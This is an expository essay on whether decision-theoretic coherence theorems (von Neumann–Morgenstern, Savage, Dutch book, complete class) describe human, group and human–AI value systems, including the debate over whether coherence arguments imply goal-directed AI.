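# Do coherence theorems about rational preferences apply to human and hybrid value systems?

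## What do the theorems say, and what would it mean to apply them to a value system?

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or ought to choose, between options whose results they may not know in advance. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. The field's best-known results are representation theorems, which prove that a certain formula describes any preferences that meet a list of conditions, called axioms. The usual formula is expected utility, which gives every possible result a number, weights each number by the probability of that result, and ranks the options by their totals. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the most famous theorem of this kind in 1944, and Leonard Savage published another in 1954.

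People often cite these theorems for much larger conclusions. One is that human beings have utility functions. Another is that human values must become coherent or leave people open to exploitation, typically through a money pump (a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it could have kept for free). A third is that a system mixing several sources of value will behave as a single agent. Each of these conclusions needs premises that the theorems don't supply, and whether those premises hold depends on who or what is choosing.

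### Preferences, outcomes and lotteries

An outcome is a final result that the agent may care about. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, applies the term to any risky option whose probabilities the chooser knows, or finds it suitable to act as if she knew. A patient who learns that an operation succeeded for 99% of a million similar patients faces a lottery in this sense. A sure thing is also a lottery, with a probability of 1 on one outcome. The notation pA + (1−p)C stands for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

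A preference relation is the set of comparisons of the form "A is at least as preferred as B", written A ≿ B, that an agent makes over a stated set of options. The agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B, when A ≿ B holds and B ≿ A does not. The agent is indifferent, written A ~ B, when both hold. The first axiom below excludes the case in which neither A ≿ B nor B ≿ A holds.

The set of options has to be very large. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns preferences over every lottery that one can build from the outcomes, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. Someone who has ranked five holidays also needs preferences over every lottery with those holidays as prizes.

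### The four axioms

Completeness is the axiom that, of any two options, at least one is at least as preferred as the other:

L ≿ M or M ≿ L, for all lotteries L and M.

A person comparing any two pension plans can usually say that she prefers one or that she does not mind which she gets. Stefánsson contrasts pension plans with outcomes as different as curing cancer and eradicating poverty, where a definite ranking is much less obvious. Whether preferences are complete also depends on what a preference is. If an agent's preferences are its choices, completeness is almost guaranteed, since the agent has to choose something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers in the field instead take preferences to be judgments about which option is better. On that view, a person may have no judgment, or may have a preferential gap, which is a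 lack of preference that persists even when one of the options is slightly improved.

Transitivity links comparisons to one another:

if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N.

The transitivity axiom requires that someone who likes apples at least as much as bananas, and bananas at least as much as oranges, also likes apples at least as much as oranges. Preferences that violate this axiom cannot be ranked numerically, because "at least as high as" is transitive for numbers.

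For a finite set of options, completeness and transitivity are enough to rank the options by number. But the numbers represent only the order of the options, so they can't be used to compare risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia shows this with two even-chance gambles. The first has prizes numbered 2 and 4, and the second has prizes numbered 0 and 5, so the first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Renumbering the top prize from 5 to 10 keeps the four prizes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which is now the higher one. The other two axioms rule out renumbering that changes which gamble has the higher average.

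Continuity is the axiom that no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it could never be outweighed:

if A ≻ B ≻ C, there is a probability p strictly between 0 and 1 such that pA + (1−p)C ~ B.

In the standard illustration, many people say that no chance of dying, however small, would be worth taking for £10. Stefánsson replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped, which means accepting a very small chance of being killed by a car. The example is better evidence of how people behave than of whether they would endorse the axiom on reflection, since hardly anyone crossing a street thinks of it as a gamble.

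Independence is the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. For all lotteries L, M and N and any p strictly between 0 and 1:

L ≿ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≿ pM + (1−p)N.

Suppose an office worker prefers tea to coffee. The drinks machine works nine days in ten and otherwise dispenses plain hot water. If her preferences satisfy independence, she still presses the button for tea, because the chance of hot water is the same for both buttons. Similarly, when two lotteries share an outcome C with the same probability q, the term q·u(C) appears in both expected utilities and cancels when they are compared.

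Stefánsson and the Stanford Encyclopedia both print only the left-to-right half of this axiom's "if and only if", and that half is slightly too weak. Suppose an agent can receive either a prize or nothing. She prefers the certain prize to every other lottery and is indifferent between all the others, including the certainty of nothing. Her preferences satisfy the one-way version and the other three axioms, but no utility function fits them. If the prize has a higher utility than nothing, a 50% chance of the prize must also be better than nothing, yet she is indifferent between the two. The two-way version, which Denti (2015) uses for his main proof in *Expected Utility*, a set of MIT lecture notes, rules out her preferences.

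The list of four axioms came after von Neumann and Morgenstern's original work. Fishburn and Wakker (1995) recount in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* that von Neumann and Morgenstern never mentioned independence explicitly, and that its absence caused great confusion until Malinvaud cleared the matter up in 1952. Jacob Marschak and John Nash had published the condition in 1950.

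Stefánsson lists a fifth axiom, which most presentations build into the definition of a lottery. Under this axiom, two lotteries are equally good if they give the same final probabilities to the same outcomes. A bet that pays £5,000 if a fair coin lands heads three times in a row is then as good as one that pays £5,000 if you draw the one yellow ball from an urn of eight. The axiom rules out an agent who likes or dislikes the gambling itself.

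### The theorem

Take a finite set of outcomes O₁, …, Oₙ, the set of all lotteries over them, and a preference relation ≿ on those lotteries. Then ≿ satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a function u, which assigns a real number to each outcome, such that for any two lotteries L and M:

L ≿ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M),

where EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ) and p₁, …, pₙ are the probabilities that L gives to the outcomes.

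The function is also unique up to positive affine transformation, meaning that a second function v represents the same preferences exactly when v = a·u + b for some numbers a > 0 and b.

People who cite the theorem tend to remember only one direction of the first "if and only if". If an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms, some utility function represents them. Conversely, if a utility function represents the preferences, they satisfy all four axioms. So a single genuine violation, anywhere in the set of lotteries, shows that no utility function over those outcomes represents the agent's preferences exactly. One may still fit them approximately, but the theorem gives no measure of how well.

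A utility function that is unique up to positive affine transformation has an arbitrary zero and unit, like a temperature scale. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degree sizes, but if one temperature gap is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit. Likewise, the ratio between two differences in utility is the same on every permitted scale, though a single utility of 0.7 means nothing on its own. Because the zero and unit are arbitrary for each person separately, the theorem provides no way to compare one person's utilities with another's.

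### How calibration produces the numbers

A small example shows why the theorem holds. Nora has a free week. She prefers going to the sea (A) to going to the mountains (B), and she prefers the mountains to staying at home (C). To find out how strong these preferences are, a friend offers her a choice between the mountains for certain and a draw that sends her to the sea with probability p and otherwise leaves her at home. She takes the draw when p is close to 1 and the mountains when p is close to 0. Continuity guarantees that she is indifferent at some value of p, and independence guarantees that there is only one such value.

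Suppose that chance is 70%. The two ends of the scale are free, so set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Then, since B ~ 0.7A + 0.3C,

u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

This one number determines Nora's preference in choices she has never faced. Suppose draw X gives her a 50% chance of the mountains and a 50% chance of home, while draw Y gives her a 40% chance of the sea and a 60% chance of home. The expected utility of X is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and that of Y is 0.4, so she prefers Y.

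The axioms give the same answer without using utilities. Nora is indifferent between the mountains and the 70–30 draw, so by independence she is also indifferent between X and a version of X in which the friend replaces the mountains with that draw. That version offers a 35% chance of the sea and a 65% chance of home. Y is preferable because it offers a larger chance of the better outcome, with a 40% chance of the sea and a 60% chance of home. Changing the utility scale doesn't change the ranking. With utilities of 30, 27 and 20 for the sea, the mountains and home, X scores 23.5 and Y scores 24.

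If Nora picks X anyway, something has gone wrong, but we can't tell what from the theorem alone. She may violate one of the axioms, her tastes may have changed between the two questions, or 70% may have been a poor measurement.

Denti's proof works the same way for any number of outcomes, using the best and worst as the ends of the scale. He first uses independence to show that a higher chance of the best outcome is always preferable. Next he takes any option in between and considers two sets of probabilities of the best outcome: those at which a draw between best and worst is at least as good as the option, and those at which the option is at least as good as the draw. By completeness the two sets together cover every probability from 0 to 1, and by continuity each contains its own endpoints, so they must share a point, which becomes the option's utility. Finally he uses independence and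 transitivity to replace each option inside a mixture with its matching draw. Any lottery is then exactly as good as a single draw between best and worst, in which the chance of the best outcome equals the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the lottery's prizes.

So a person with n outcomes to rank needs only n − 2 such calibrations to fix her preferences among infinitely many lotteries. So few are enough entirely because her preferences satisfy the axioms. The calibrations cover only the stated outcomes, so we can't infer from Nora's answers how she would rank a week in Paris unless somebody has asked her about it.

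### When nobody supplies the probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes probabilities as given, but in most decisions they are not. Savage's theorem covers these decisions. Buchak's *Decision Theory* retells his example of a cook who must decide whether to break a sixth egg into an omelet without knowing whether the egg is rotten. In Savage's terms, the egg's condition is a state of the world, and an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. Breaking the egg yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and a ruined omelet if it is rotten. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences over acts satisfy his axioms, they determine a unique probability for each set of states and a utility function, unique up to positive affine transformation, such that the agent prefers acts with higher expected utility. The first axiom combines completeness and transitivity, and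 the second, the sure-thing principle, plays much the same role as independence. The theorist can thus derive probabilities from preferences. For example, a person who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails counts as thinking heads more likely. But the theorem requires preferences over an even larger set of options, including acts that nobody could perform, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia's act of getting a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

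### Three uses of one theorem

A representation theorem is a piece of mathematics, and people put it to work in at least three ways that need different support.

In the descriptive use, a theorist claims that an agent's actual preferences satisfy the axioms, at least roughly, so that an expected-utility formula describes them. Evidence about the agent's choices can confirm or refute this claim. Buchak distinguishes a related use, which she calls interpretive, in which a philosopher assumes that a person comes close to maximizing expected utility and infers her beliefs and desires from her preferences. The philosopher treats an occasional lapse as carelessness or weakness of will and keeps the interpretation, whereas a theorist who only wants an accurate model of behaviour would include a predictable lapse in the model.

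The normative use concerns how an agent ought to choose. The Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* describes it in three steps: lay down axioms on preferences, argue that rationality requires them, and prove that any preferences satisfying them have an expected-utility representation. Only the last step is mathematics. The "ought" comes from the second step, which is easy to skip. For example, abramdemski's entry in *VNM Theorem*, on the forum LessWrong, correctly states the result as a claim about preferences that satisfy four assumptions, then adds in parentheses that "rational decision making is best-average-case decision making". This follows only if one already accepts the four assumptions as requirements of rationality.

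Even if we grant the middle step, the resulting norm is looser than it sounds. Buchak distinguishes two readings of "maximize expected utility". On the first, the agent has a utility function and must maximize its expectation. On the second, there must be some utility function whose expectation she maximizes. The axioms are equivalent only to the second reading, which an agent whose preferences conflict can satisfy by changing whichever of them she likes.

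The predictive use of the theorem is to claim that an agent whose preferences violate the axioms today will satisfy them later, because reflection, experience, repeated losses or competition will push it that way. Forecasting Nora's choice between draws X and Y belongs instead to the descriptive use, because it extends a description of the preferences she has now. (Buchak also places this kind of prediction under descriptive theory.) A prediction of change needs a mechanism and evidence that the mechanism works. The theorem provides neither, because its axioms concern one fixed preference relation and do not refer to time.

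Suppose Nora prefers the sea to the mountains, the mountains to home, and home to the sea. The theorem implies that no utility function represents her preferences among the three. Whether she has made a mistake is a separate, philosophical question, which depends on whether rationality requires transitivity. It is a question for psychology whether she will still have the cycle next year.

These claims are easy to conflate, and economists have long done so. According to the chapter *Rationality, Preferences and Utility Theory*, many of economists' generalizations about how people choose are also claims about how they rationally ought to choose, which has no parallel in chemistry.

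### From preference relations to value systems

The theorems are about preference relations, but the larger conclusions drawn from them are about values. A value system is whatever determines how a person, a group or a composite system compares options. A human value system consists of one person's tastes, aims, loyalties and moral convictions, and any habits she has for weighing them against each other. It may or may not amount to a single preference relation.

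Before any axiom can be applied to a value system, someone has to list the outcomes and decide how finely to describe them. They also need a rule for deriving comparisons between outcomes from the value system, whether by observing choices, asking for judgments or counting votes. The comparisons have to stay stable long enough to form a single relation. If the rule doesn't produce one, the theorem can't be applied to the system, but this doesn't show that the theorem is false of it.

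The difficulty is greatest for value systems with more than one source. "Hybrid value system" has no settled meaning in the literature. The working definition here is a value system that combines different kinds of value, the values of several agents, or the values of a person and an AI system.

A single person can have a hybrid value system. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a buyer who compares cars by whichever feature stands out in each pair. Between cars A and B it is speed, and B is no worse than A. Between B and C it is safety, and C is no worse than B. Between A and C it is beauty, and the comparisons of speed and safety don't determine which of the two she will find more beautiful. The philosopher Larry Temkin and others argue that there is no reason to expect transitivity here. John Broome disagrees. He holds that the desirability of a fully described car cannot depend on which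 other car it is compared with, and that if the comparison changes how the buyer sees the car, the description of the option should include that. The dispute is partly about what the buyer's options are, so it arises before anyone can test whether her preferences are transitive.

A family of three deciding whether to move to the coast, move to the city or stay put is an example of a hybrid made of several agents. Each member may have a complete and transitive ranking of the three options and of every lottery over them. The family's value system consists of those rankings plus a procedure for combining them, such as a majority vote or a parent's veto. Different procedures can produce different comparisons from the same rankings. Some theorists also describe a single person as a set of sub-agents with their own aims.

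The remaining kind pairs a person with an AI system. In *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I*, Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó (2026) study hybrid coalitions, in which a human and an AI each propose an action and only one proposal is carried out. Control can change at each step, under a rule based on how far their patterns of choice diverge. In one example, the human assigns utilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 to outcomes A, B and C, and the AI assigns 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so their rankings are opposite. Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó then pool the comparisons made at successive moments. While the human is in control, the pair ranks A above B and B above C. When control passes to the AI, the pair ranks C above A. The pooled preferences therefore form a cycle, even though both parties satisfy all four axioms throughout.

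## What does a utility function tell us about the values behind the choices?

Nora's friend gave the mountains a utility of 0.7 only because Nora was indifferent between the mountains and a draw with a 70% chance of the sea. The number doesn't measure how much she would enjoy the mountains. The theorem implies only that Nora chooses *as if* she gave each outcome a number and maximized the expected total. It doesn't establish what goes on in her head or what she values.

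### The "as if" reading

Expected utility theory doesn't require anyone to calculate expected utility. According to the Encyclopedia.com article, a rational agent need not even have the concept, because the theory assesses the results of decision procedures and is not itself a procedure. Nora may go by gut feeling or ask her sister, and if the resulting preferences satisfy the axioms, the formula describes them.

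Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, takes "agents maximize utility" to mean only that people choose the option they rank highest among those they believe they can have. He warns that the phrase makes utility sound like a special good behind all action, but utility is not something that people pursue.

Decision theorists now typically use utility as a measure of preference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, whereas Bentham and Mill used the word for pleasure or happiness. Utility in the modern sense is not a measure of welfare, because people can prefer things that are bad for them. If a father prefers dying to letting his child die, his utility function gives the higher number to the outcome in which he dies. Hausman's example is Abigail, who wants the Republicans to regain the US Senate but rightly believes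 that a Democratic majority would be better for her. John Broome, by contrast, takes utilities to measure how good outcomes objectively are. This reading is consistent with the mathematics but not established by it.

Finally, a utility is not a reason for acting. If someone asks Nora why she chose the sea, answering that it had the higher utility only repeats that she preferred it. Her reason may be that she likes swimming. Hausman points out that explanations by preference become informative when they connect an action to its consequences. How someone voted between two past candidates helps predict her vote between two new ones only if it is evidence of which policies and personalities she prefers.

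### Different minds, same preferences

People with opposite preferences can make the same choice. Hausman retells an example from Francesco Guala in which Vincent and Tony both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but falsely believes that it is closed. An observer can't infer either man's preference from where he eats without knowing what he believes.

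Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that we can't deduce a person's beliefs and desires from her preferences, even if we know all her preferences and they satisfy the axioms. One can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller, though it isn't one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty without changing his preferences. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem yields the same probabilities and utilities for him as before, but they no longer describe his mind. Such a mind may be impossible, but that is a claim about psychology and doesn't follow from the theorem.

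A more ordinary case is the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Ada, the walker, gives rain a probability of 0.6. She values staying dry but having to carry the umbrella at 5, whatever the weather. She values walking without it at 0 in rain and 10 otherwise. Ben and Cleo, added here for comparison, differ from her in their beliefs, values or ways of combining them.

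| | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of belief in rain / no rain | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.36 / 0.16 |
| Value of taking the umbrella in rain / no rain | 5 / 5 | 15 / 2.5 | 5 / 5 |
| Value of leaving it in rain / no rain | 0 / 10 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 10 |
| Weight on each value | the belief | the belief | the square root of the belief |
| Total for taking / leaving | 5 / 4 | 5 / 4 | 5 / 4 |

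Ben thinks rain is much less likely than Ada does, but what happens in rain matters three times as much to him as it does to her, and what happens in dry weather matters half as much. These differences cancel out for every possible act, so he and Ada have identical preferences. Cleo's degrees of belief add up to 0.52, so they aren't probabilities, but her unusual way of weighting them gives the same totals.

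This is consistent with Savage's proof that preferences determine a unique probability, because his result covers only representations in which beliefs are probabilities, the agent maximizes expected utility, and an outcome has the same utility in every state. Ben fails the last condition, since being dry with an umbrella is worth more to him when it rains. Meacham and Weisberg note that real people arguably value things this way. Cleo fails the first two conditions. Meacham and Weisberg give a stranger belief function of their own, 1/(1−p) − 2, which turns a probability of 0.5 into 0, 0.75 into 2 and certainty into infinity. It violates every axiom of probability but keeps the order of the beliefs, so a person who had it could still prefer to stake a prize on whichever event she believed in more.

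The philosopher Lyle Zynda concludes that only the features common to all such representations are real. He considers only beliefs that fit a person's willingness to stake prizes, which leaves out Ben. Ada and Cleo both believe in rain more strongly than in dry weather, Ada by a factor of 1.5 and Cleo by 2.25, but on Zynda's view that difference is only a matter of notation. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much, because we could no longer say that someone finds one thing *much* more likely than another. Anyone would instantly stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but would have to think about whether to stake it on Bush or Dick Cheney being one. The size of the gap between the beliefs seems to explain why one choice takes longer.

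A constructivist gives a more radical reply, defining a person's utilities and degrees of belief as the functions that the theorem constructs from her preferences, so the functions cannot misdescribe them. This definition is permissible, but Meacham and Weisberg identify two problems with it. A person whose preferences violate the axioms, as many people's do in experiments, would have no utilities or degrees of belief in this sense. And the advice to maximize expected utility would be empty, because everyone who had a utility function would already be following it.

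The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* offers the milder defence that if someone's preferences fit the expected-utility form, the best explanation may be that she really has the corresponding beliefs and desires. This is reasonable, but it is an argument from evidence, and it weakens when a rival account fits her choices just as well. Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014) favours the opposite order, starting from beliefs justified by their closeness to the truth and deriving a norm for preferences from them.

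Preferences can also reflect things we wouldn't ordinarily call beliefs or values. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. We can include the fear of cockroaches in the utility function, along with every other impulse, bias and habit. Meacham and Weisberg object that utility is then merely whatever remains of preference after we factor out belief. This is a serious loss for a theorist who wants to know what a person values, since the person may regard the fear as an obstacle to getting what she wants.

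### What counts as one outcome?

Meacham and Weisberg also describe shoppers who will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. The saving is $10 both times. To defend the shoppers' consistency, we have to count saving $10 on groceries as a different outcome from saving $10 on a computer, perhaps because the grocery saving feels like a better bargain.

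Hausman's breakfast example has the same structure. Someone prefers bread to cereal when there is butter in the house, and cereal to bread when there isn't. If the outcomes are "bread" and "cereal", she strictly prefers each to the other, which no preference relation allows. The conflict disappears if we count bread with butter and bread without butter as separate outcomes:

bread with butter ≻ cereal ≻ bread without butter.

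This is reasonable because butter obviously affects how much people want bread, but many other things might affect a preference too. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one, for example, depends on his dinner, his diet, his stomach and the risk to his suit. Hausman concludes that preferences can fully satisfy the axioms only if the options are complete states of the world.

Johanna Thoma, one of the philosophers Hausman is answering, argues that people have preferences over things like coffee and tea, not over anything so detailed. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning for the taste and tea the next, because she has an important meeting and coffee would make her nervous. Hausman answers that the description need only add whether staying calm matters that day. A sore throat may make the prediction wrong later, but leaving out details does no harm as long as they don't affect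 the choice being studied.

That is sensible advice for someone predicting choices. It is less help to someone who wants to know whether a person is irrational, because a critic and a defender will want to stop in different places. Broome's example of this is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, and staying at home to visiting Rome. Offered mountaineering or home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks that staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle:

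home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home.

Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down Rome is one outcome, and staying at home after turning down the mountains is another. With home split in two, his preferences are transitive:

home, having refused Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, having refused the mountains.

In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović recounts Broome's warning that this strategy can make the requirements of rationality vacuous. Any cycle of preferences disappears if we're allowed to include the rejected alternative in the description of each outcome. We also can't tell by observation whether Maurice really distinguishes the two ways of staying at home, because each comes with its own alternative and he can never choose between them.

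Broome therefore proposes that we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If a person may reasonably care about not being a coward, Maurice's split is legitimate. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes a person who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. She could also separate "a quince when the alternative was an apple" from other quinces. Unless she has a good reason to care which fruit she turned down, Broome's rule disallows the split and her preferences remain cyclic.

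Broome's rule makes transitivity a real constraint again, but it also brings back questions about which desires are appropriate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets those questions aside. Two people could accept all four axioms, agree about everything Maurice does, and still disagree about whether he violates transitivity, because only one of them thinks cowardice is worth caring about.

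One could instead let Maurice decide which differences between outcomes count. That keeps the theory minimal, but then nobody can find him inconsistent without asking him, and he can always answer that the context mattered. A theorist can even write a moral duty into the outcomes this way, by treating money gained by breaking a promise as a different outcome from money gained honestly.

### When the outcomes are whole histories

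The limit of this process is to treat the entire history of the world as a single outcome. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has used this case to argue that the theorems don't show that an intelligent system must pursue goals. His argument rests on others' earlier observation that any behaviour is optimal under some utility function over histories.

The construction is short. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let π(h) be the action that the agent in fact takes after h. Define

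u(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and u(h, a) = 0 otherwise,

and add up the scores over time. The agent earns 1 at every step, which is the maximum, so it maximizes this function whatever it does.

A robot twitches left (L) or right (R) once a second for three seconds, following a random list in its memory that happens to be L, R, R. If we assign a utility of 1 to the history LRR and 0 to the other seven possible histories, the robot has done as well as possible. If it instead decides each twitch by tossing a fair coin and produces LRR, we can still write down this function afterwards, but the function fits only the twitches that occurred, not the coin-tossing. Before the tosses, the robot has a one-in-eight chance of producing LRR, so its expected utility is 1/8, while a plan to twitch LRR on purpose would score 1. We can make the coin-tossing optimal by giving all eight histories the same utility,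 but the robot is then indifferent between them, and any other policy would be just as good.

Neither function makes the robot want to twitch. A robot that wanted to twitch for as long as possible would have a reason to protect its power supply, and this robot has no such reason. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the point with a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller has spent money to end up where she started, but there is nothing wrong with her preferences if she wanted a trip to Paris.

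Shah's observation is about behaviour. It doesn't make the axioms empty, because if we could ask an agent to compare lotteries over whole histories, its answers might still violate independence. But a record of what the agent did shows only one history, so it contains no such answers.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the construction but adds that if modelling an agent as an expected-utility maximizer is useful to an observer, the agent's behaviour will seem goal-directed to that observer. The utility function for LRR is not useful in this way, because nobody can write it down without first knowing every twitch.

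Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, makes a more substantial reply. She agrees that coherence doesn't logically rule out any behaviour, but argues that it can still make some behaviour more likely. Whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on those an outsider could invent for it. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy sitting there. The other couple are stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we'd expect the second to drive off once its passengers settle their argument.

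Her more detailed example is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week but can't attend the morning classes. Perhaps it wanted exactly that sequence of purchases. But if its internal workings favour having a membership, getting a better one and saving money, and weight these aims differently in different comparisons, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has some reason to change.

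Grace expects such changes to be modest. A creature that will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to develop a strong preference for one exact sequence of trades. It will also waste less, and so pursue its aims more effectively. But if it consistently values red balls at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and at ten on other days, it isn't incoherent and has no internal pressure to change, because its own preferences determine whether a red ball on Tuesday is a different outcome from a red ball on another day.

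The strength of this pressure is unclear. AI Impacts lists four conditions that would have to hold before an entity changed without outside intervention: it can detect the inconsistency, the likely loss is large enough to matter, the prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent, and it can alter its own preferences. An entity without preferences of the relevant kind would face no such pressure.

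Grace also posted her essay on the forum LessWrong, where Shah replied, and the two mostly agreed. Grace distinguished having goals weakly, with some drive towards something at least some of the time, from having them strongly, by pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah accepted that coherence arguments can explain a move from weak goals to strong ones, though he didn't know how large the effect would be. He was disputing the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals at all.

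Richard Ngo raised a harder problem in the same discussion, which is that nobody has explained what "internal preferences" are. When Grace tries to define them in a footnote, she falls back on a tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes, which again describes behaviour. Ngo compares utility to a game character's health points, which are clearly related to health but would be a poor guide for designing an artificial liver. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a theory of health points would still be a great advance if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first, and Ngo agreed that it might have such uses. Ngo's objection doesn't refute Grace's argument, since the quarrelling couple plainly differ from the contented one, but it does mean that her argument is easiest to apply where we can identify the conflicting parts separately, as we can with two people in a car.

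### Fine and coarse descriptions

Defining outcomes more finely makes it harder to show that a person's preferences are inconsistent, but also harder to use them to predict her choices. If the only outcomes are "bread" and "cereal", two breakfasts can reveal an inconsistency, but if her preferences are consistent, a single comparison predicts what she will choose every morning. If the outcomes are whole histories, no series of breakfasts could reveal an inconsistency or help to predict the next one. Similarly, the twitching robot has 1,024 possible sequences after ten seconds, and a utility function that assigns 1 to the sequence that occurred contains no information about the eleventh twitch.

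Separating bread with butter from bread without it falls between these extremes. The ranking of three outcomes predicts her choice on any morning if we know whether there is butter, and the prediction can turn out to be wrong. If she takes cereal one day when there is butter, we can conclude that her preferences are inconsistent or have changed, or we can split the outcomes again because she was late for work. Each new split protects the axioms from another counterexample but gives up some of the predictions that made the utility function useful.

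Fine-grained descriptions make the axioms easy to satisfy only if we infer preferences from behaviour. If preferences are instead rankings in a person's mind, as Hausman argues against Thoma, such descriptions make completeness much harder to satisfy. The person must then rank complete states of the world, which Hausman says would take "fantastically complete knowledge". So if the claim that someone's values amount to a utility function over histories is about her behaviour, almost anything she did would fit it. If the claim is about how she ranks things in her mind, it is almost certainly false.

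## Are agents that break the axioms bound to lose?

Someone could accept that people's preferences violate the axioms and still think that people ought to care, because violations are expensive. This is the idea behind the coherence argument, which has two premises:

1. If no expected-utility formula describes an agent's preferences, the agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently capable agents don't pursue dominated strategies.

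If so, an expected-utility formula would describe the preferences of any sufficiently capable agent. Replacing "sufficiently capable" with "rational" turns this prediction into a normative claim about people.

A dominated strategy is a plan that is worse than another available plan in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2017), an influential statement of the argument, gives the example of Alice, who has eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She now has five apples and an orange, so she would have done better not to trade, whatever an orange is worth to her.

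Alice's mistake is obvious. Premise 1 is much more general, and its defenders usually present it as established mathematics.

### What the cited theorems assume

| Result | What it assumes | What it establishes | Role of dominated strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern; Savage | Preferences that satisfy the axioms, including completeness and transitivity | An expected-utility representation | None |
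| Bolker–Jeffrey | Complete and transitive preferences over propositions, plus further axioms | A similar representation | None |
| Cox | Numerical degrees of belief that combine in consistent ways | The beliefs are probabilities, after rescaling | None |
| Dutch book | An agent who trades bets at prices that match her beliefs | She is open to a sure loss unless her beliefs follow the rules of probability | Central, but only beliefs are at issue |
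| Complete class | A utility for every action in every state | Undominated policies maximize expected utility for some probabilities | Central, but the utilities are an input |

The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem differs from Savage's mainly in what a person ranks. It treats acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, so a person ranks "I take the umbrella" and "it rains" on one scale, roughly as pieces of good or bad news. Cox's theorem doesn't concern preferences.

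A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses the bettor money however things turn out. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone assigns a 60% chance to a coin landing heads and a 70% chance to it landing tails. She is offered a trade in which she gives up one apple and gets back 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails. She values this at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so she accepts and loses a fifth of an apple for certain.

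The same method works for conditional probabilities. Suppose she charges 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 70 cents for one that pays $1 if the match is cancelled, with a refund if it stays dry. These prices imply a 42% chance of both rain and a cancelled match, yet she charges only 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if both happen. A bookmaker who sells her ten of each of the first two tickets and buys ten of the third makes $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains. The example assumes that she buys and sells at the same price, which Yudkowsky concedes would be unwise in real life. More importantly, it concerns only her beliefs. Nora could have flawless beliefs about every coin and every weather forecast and still prefer the sea to the mountains, the mountains to home, and home to the sea.

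Statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to premise 1, and Yudkowsky calls it the real argument. Suppose Ada values taking her umbrella at 5 in any weather, and leaving it at 0 in rain and 10 in dry weather. She also has a thin raincoat, worth 2 in rain and 6 in dry weather. The raincoat beats the umbrella only if the chance of rain is below 25%, and it beats going without only if that chance is above two-thirds, so it is never her best option, whatever probability she gives to rain. It is also dominated, because tossing a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella averages 2.5 in rain and 7.5 in dry weather, which is better than the raincoat in both cases. The theorem guarantees that, in finite problems, an option is dominated in this way exactly when no probability would make it the best choice.

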